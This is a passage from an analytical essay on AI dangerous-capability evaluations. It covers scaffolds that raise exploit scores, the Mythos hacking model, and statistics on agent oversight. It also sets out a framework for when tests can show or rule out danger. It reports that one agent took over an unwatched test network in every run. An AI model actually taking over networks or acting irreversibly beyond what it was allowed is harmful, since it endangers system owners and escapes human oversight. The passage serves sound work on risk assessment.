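These findings come from Anthropic, which sells agents, and its model Claude made the classifications. Anthropic could not see whether a customer reviewed an action later or whether the action was part of a simulation. The averages also hide some of the cases that matter most. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. And if 0.8% of actions are irreversible, that is still about 8,000 per million.

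The more serious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that criminals need not be as cautious as hospitals. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and cannot accept many failures, but an extortion gang can if most of them do it no harm. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, similarly accepts their points about reliability and slow adoption but argues that they understate AI's impact. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for accidents that would happen only after institutions had handed important work to agents. It has some force for biological weapons, where a failed attempt might set an attacker back months. It is weakest for hacking, where an attacker can often just try again.

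### The case that tests understate it

People who worry that evaluations understate risk point out that a model may fail a test because of how it was tested. Barnett and Thiergart give an example. In the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 5% on exploiting one common type of software flaw. A new scaffold, Project Naptime, raised the same model's score to 71% on one attempt and 100% with several. An evaluator who had treated the first result as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of 20.

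Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluators have no principled way to know when they have elicited a model's full abilities. They consider this especially serious for AI systems acting on their own, which might use abilities that no tester had found.

Fast progress makes any reassuring result go out of date. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a safety margin that allows for a fourfold increase lasts about seven months. Barnett and Thiergart add that the early signs of a dangerous ability could appear at the same time as the ability itself, which would leave no warning.

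The CyberSecEval example supports only a limited conclusion, because Project Naptime's 71% is also a laboratory score. A better scaffold corrects for weak elicitation, but it doesn't add defenders or remove hints, so a score that understated risk can end up overstating it. Progress is a reason to repeat tests often, but it doesn't justify raising the estimate for today's model.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model's failure on a dangerous-capability test can count as evidence of safety. In principle, they say, evaluators could rule out misuse of an existing model, as long as the evaluators are better than attackers at finding its dangerous uses and nobody steals the weights.

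### Two readings of Mythos

Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May, a month after Claude Mythos Preview's release, that the early alarm looked exaggerated. But only selected organizations had the model, so a quiet month was weak evidence about what would happen if criminals had it.

The following month, Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measured how well models write exploits, and it was less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organizations that used it, the number of serious published vulnerabilities in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's program offered up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found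 many of the same flaws with as much spending.

In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools, though this may be partly because those tools had left few flaws to find. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain, which seems right. "Overhyped" is too broad a verdict because the evidence for the two skills was so different.

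### Showing danger and ruling it out

Suppose a developer would have to act if a particular actor could succeed at a dangerous task more than some fraction $\theta$ of the time. To show that the model is dangerous, an evaluator needs a lower bound on the actor's success rate that is above $\theta$. To rule the danger out, the evaluator needs an upper bound that is below $\theta$. Which of these a test can provide depends on the direction of its errors:

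| | The agent succeeds often | The agent rarely succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test harder than deployment | Good evidence of danger | Inconclusive |
| Test easier than deployment | Inconclusive | Good evidence against danger |

A test counts as easier than deployment only if the evaluators drew out the model's abilities at least as well as the actor could. Otherwise, the test is easier in some ways and harder in others, and neither a pass nor a failure is enough, without further argument, to show whether the model could do the task in deployment.

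A flawed test can therefore show danger even if it cannot rule it out. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in all 12 runs, which was strong evidence that it could take over similar networks that nobody was watching. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the same range do not show that Sol is safe, since weak elicitation may explain them.

Ruling out danger also takes far more runs. If an agent fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, which would cost around $50,000 at the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. Even a 1% rate may not be low enough. If only one in a hundred failed tries ends the operation, an attacker who succeeds on 1% of tries has about a 50% chance of eventually succeeding.

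Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, asked for both kinds of evidence in a 2025 call for proposals. It wanted tests hard enough that a high score would be compelling evidence of serious danger, and reliable upper bounds on what agents can do "within available budgets". An upper bound is easier to establish when it is limited to a budget. An evaluator may be able to show that nobody is likely to complete an attack with a certain model for $1,000, even if nobody can say what a government could do with the same model. But the claim has to be reassessed when tokens become cheaper or someone publishes a better scaffold.

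Developers don't always need either bound to act. The companies that added biological safeguards in 2025 had neither, but acting was reasonable because they could loosen the safeguards later if better evidence arrived. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, which may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act on weak evidence but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive proof.

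A developer that plans to publish a model's weights first needs an upper bound that holds even for fine-tuning methods nobody has invented yet.
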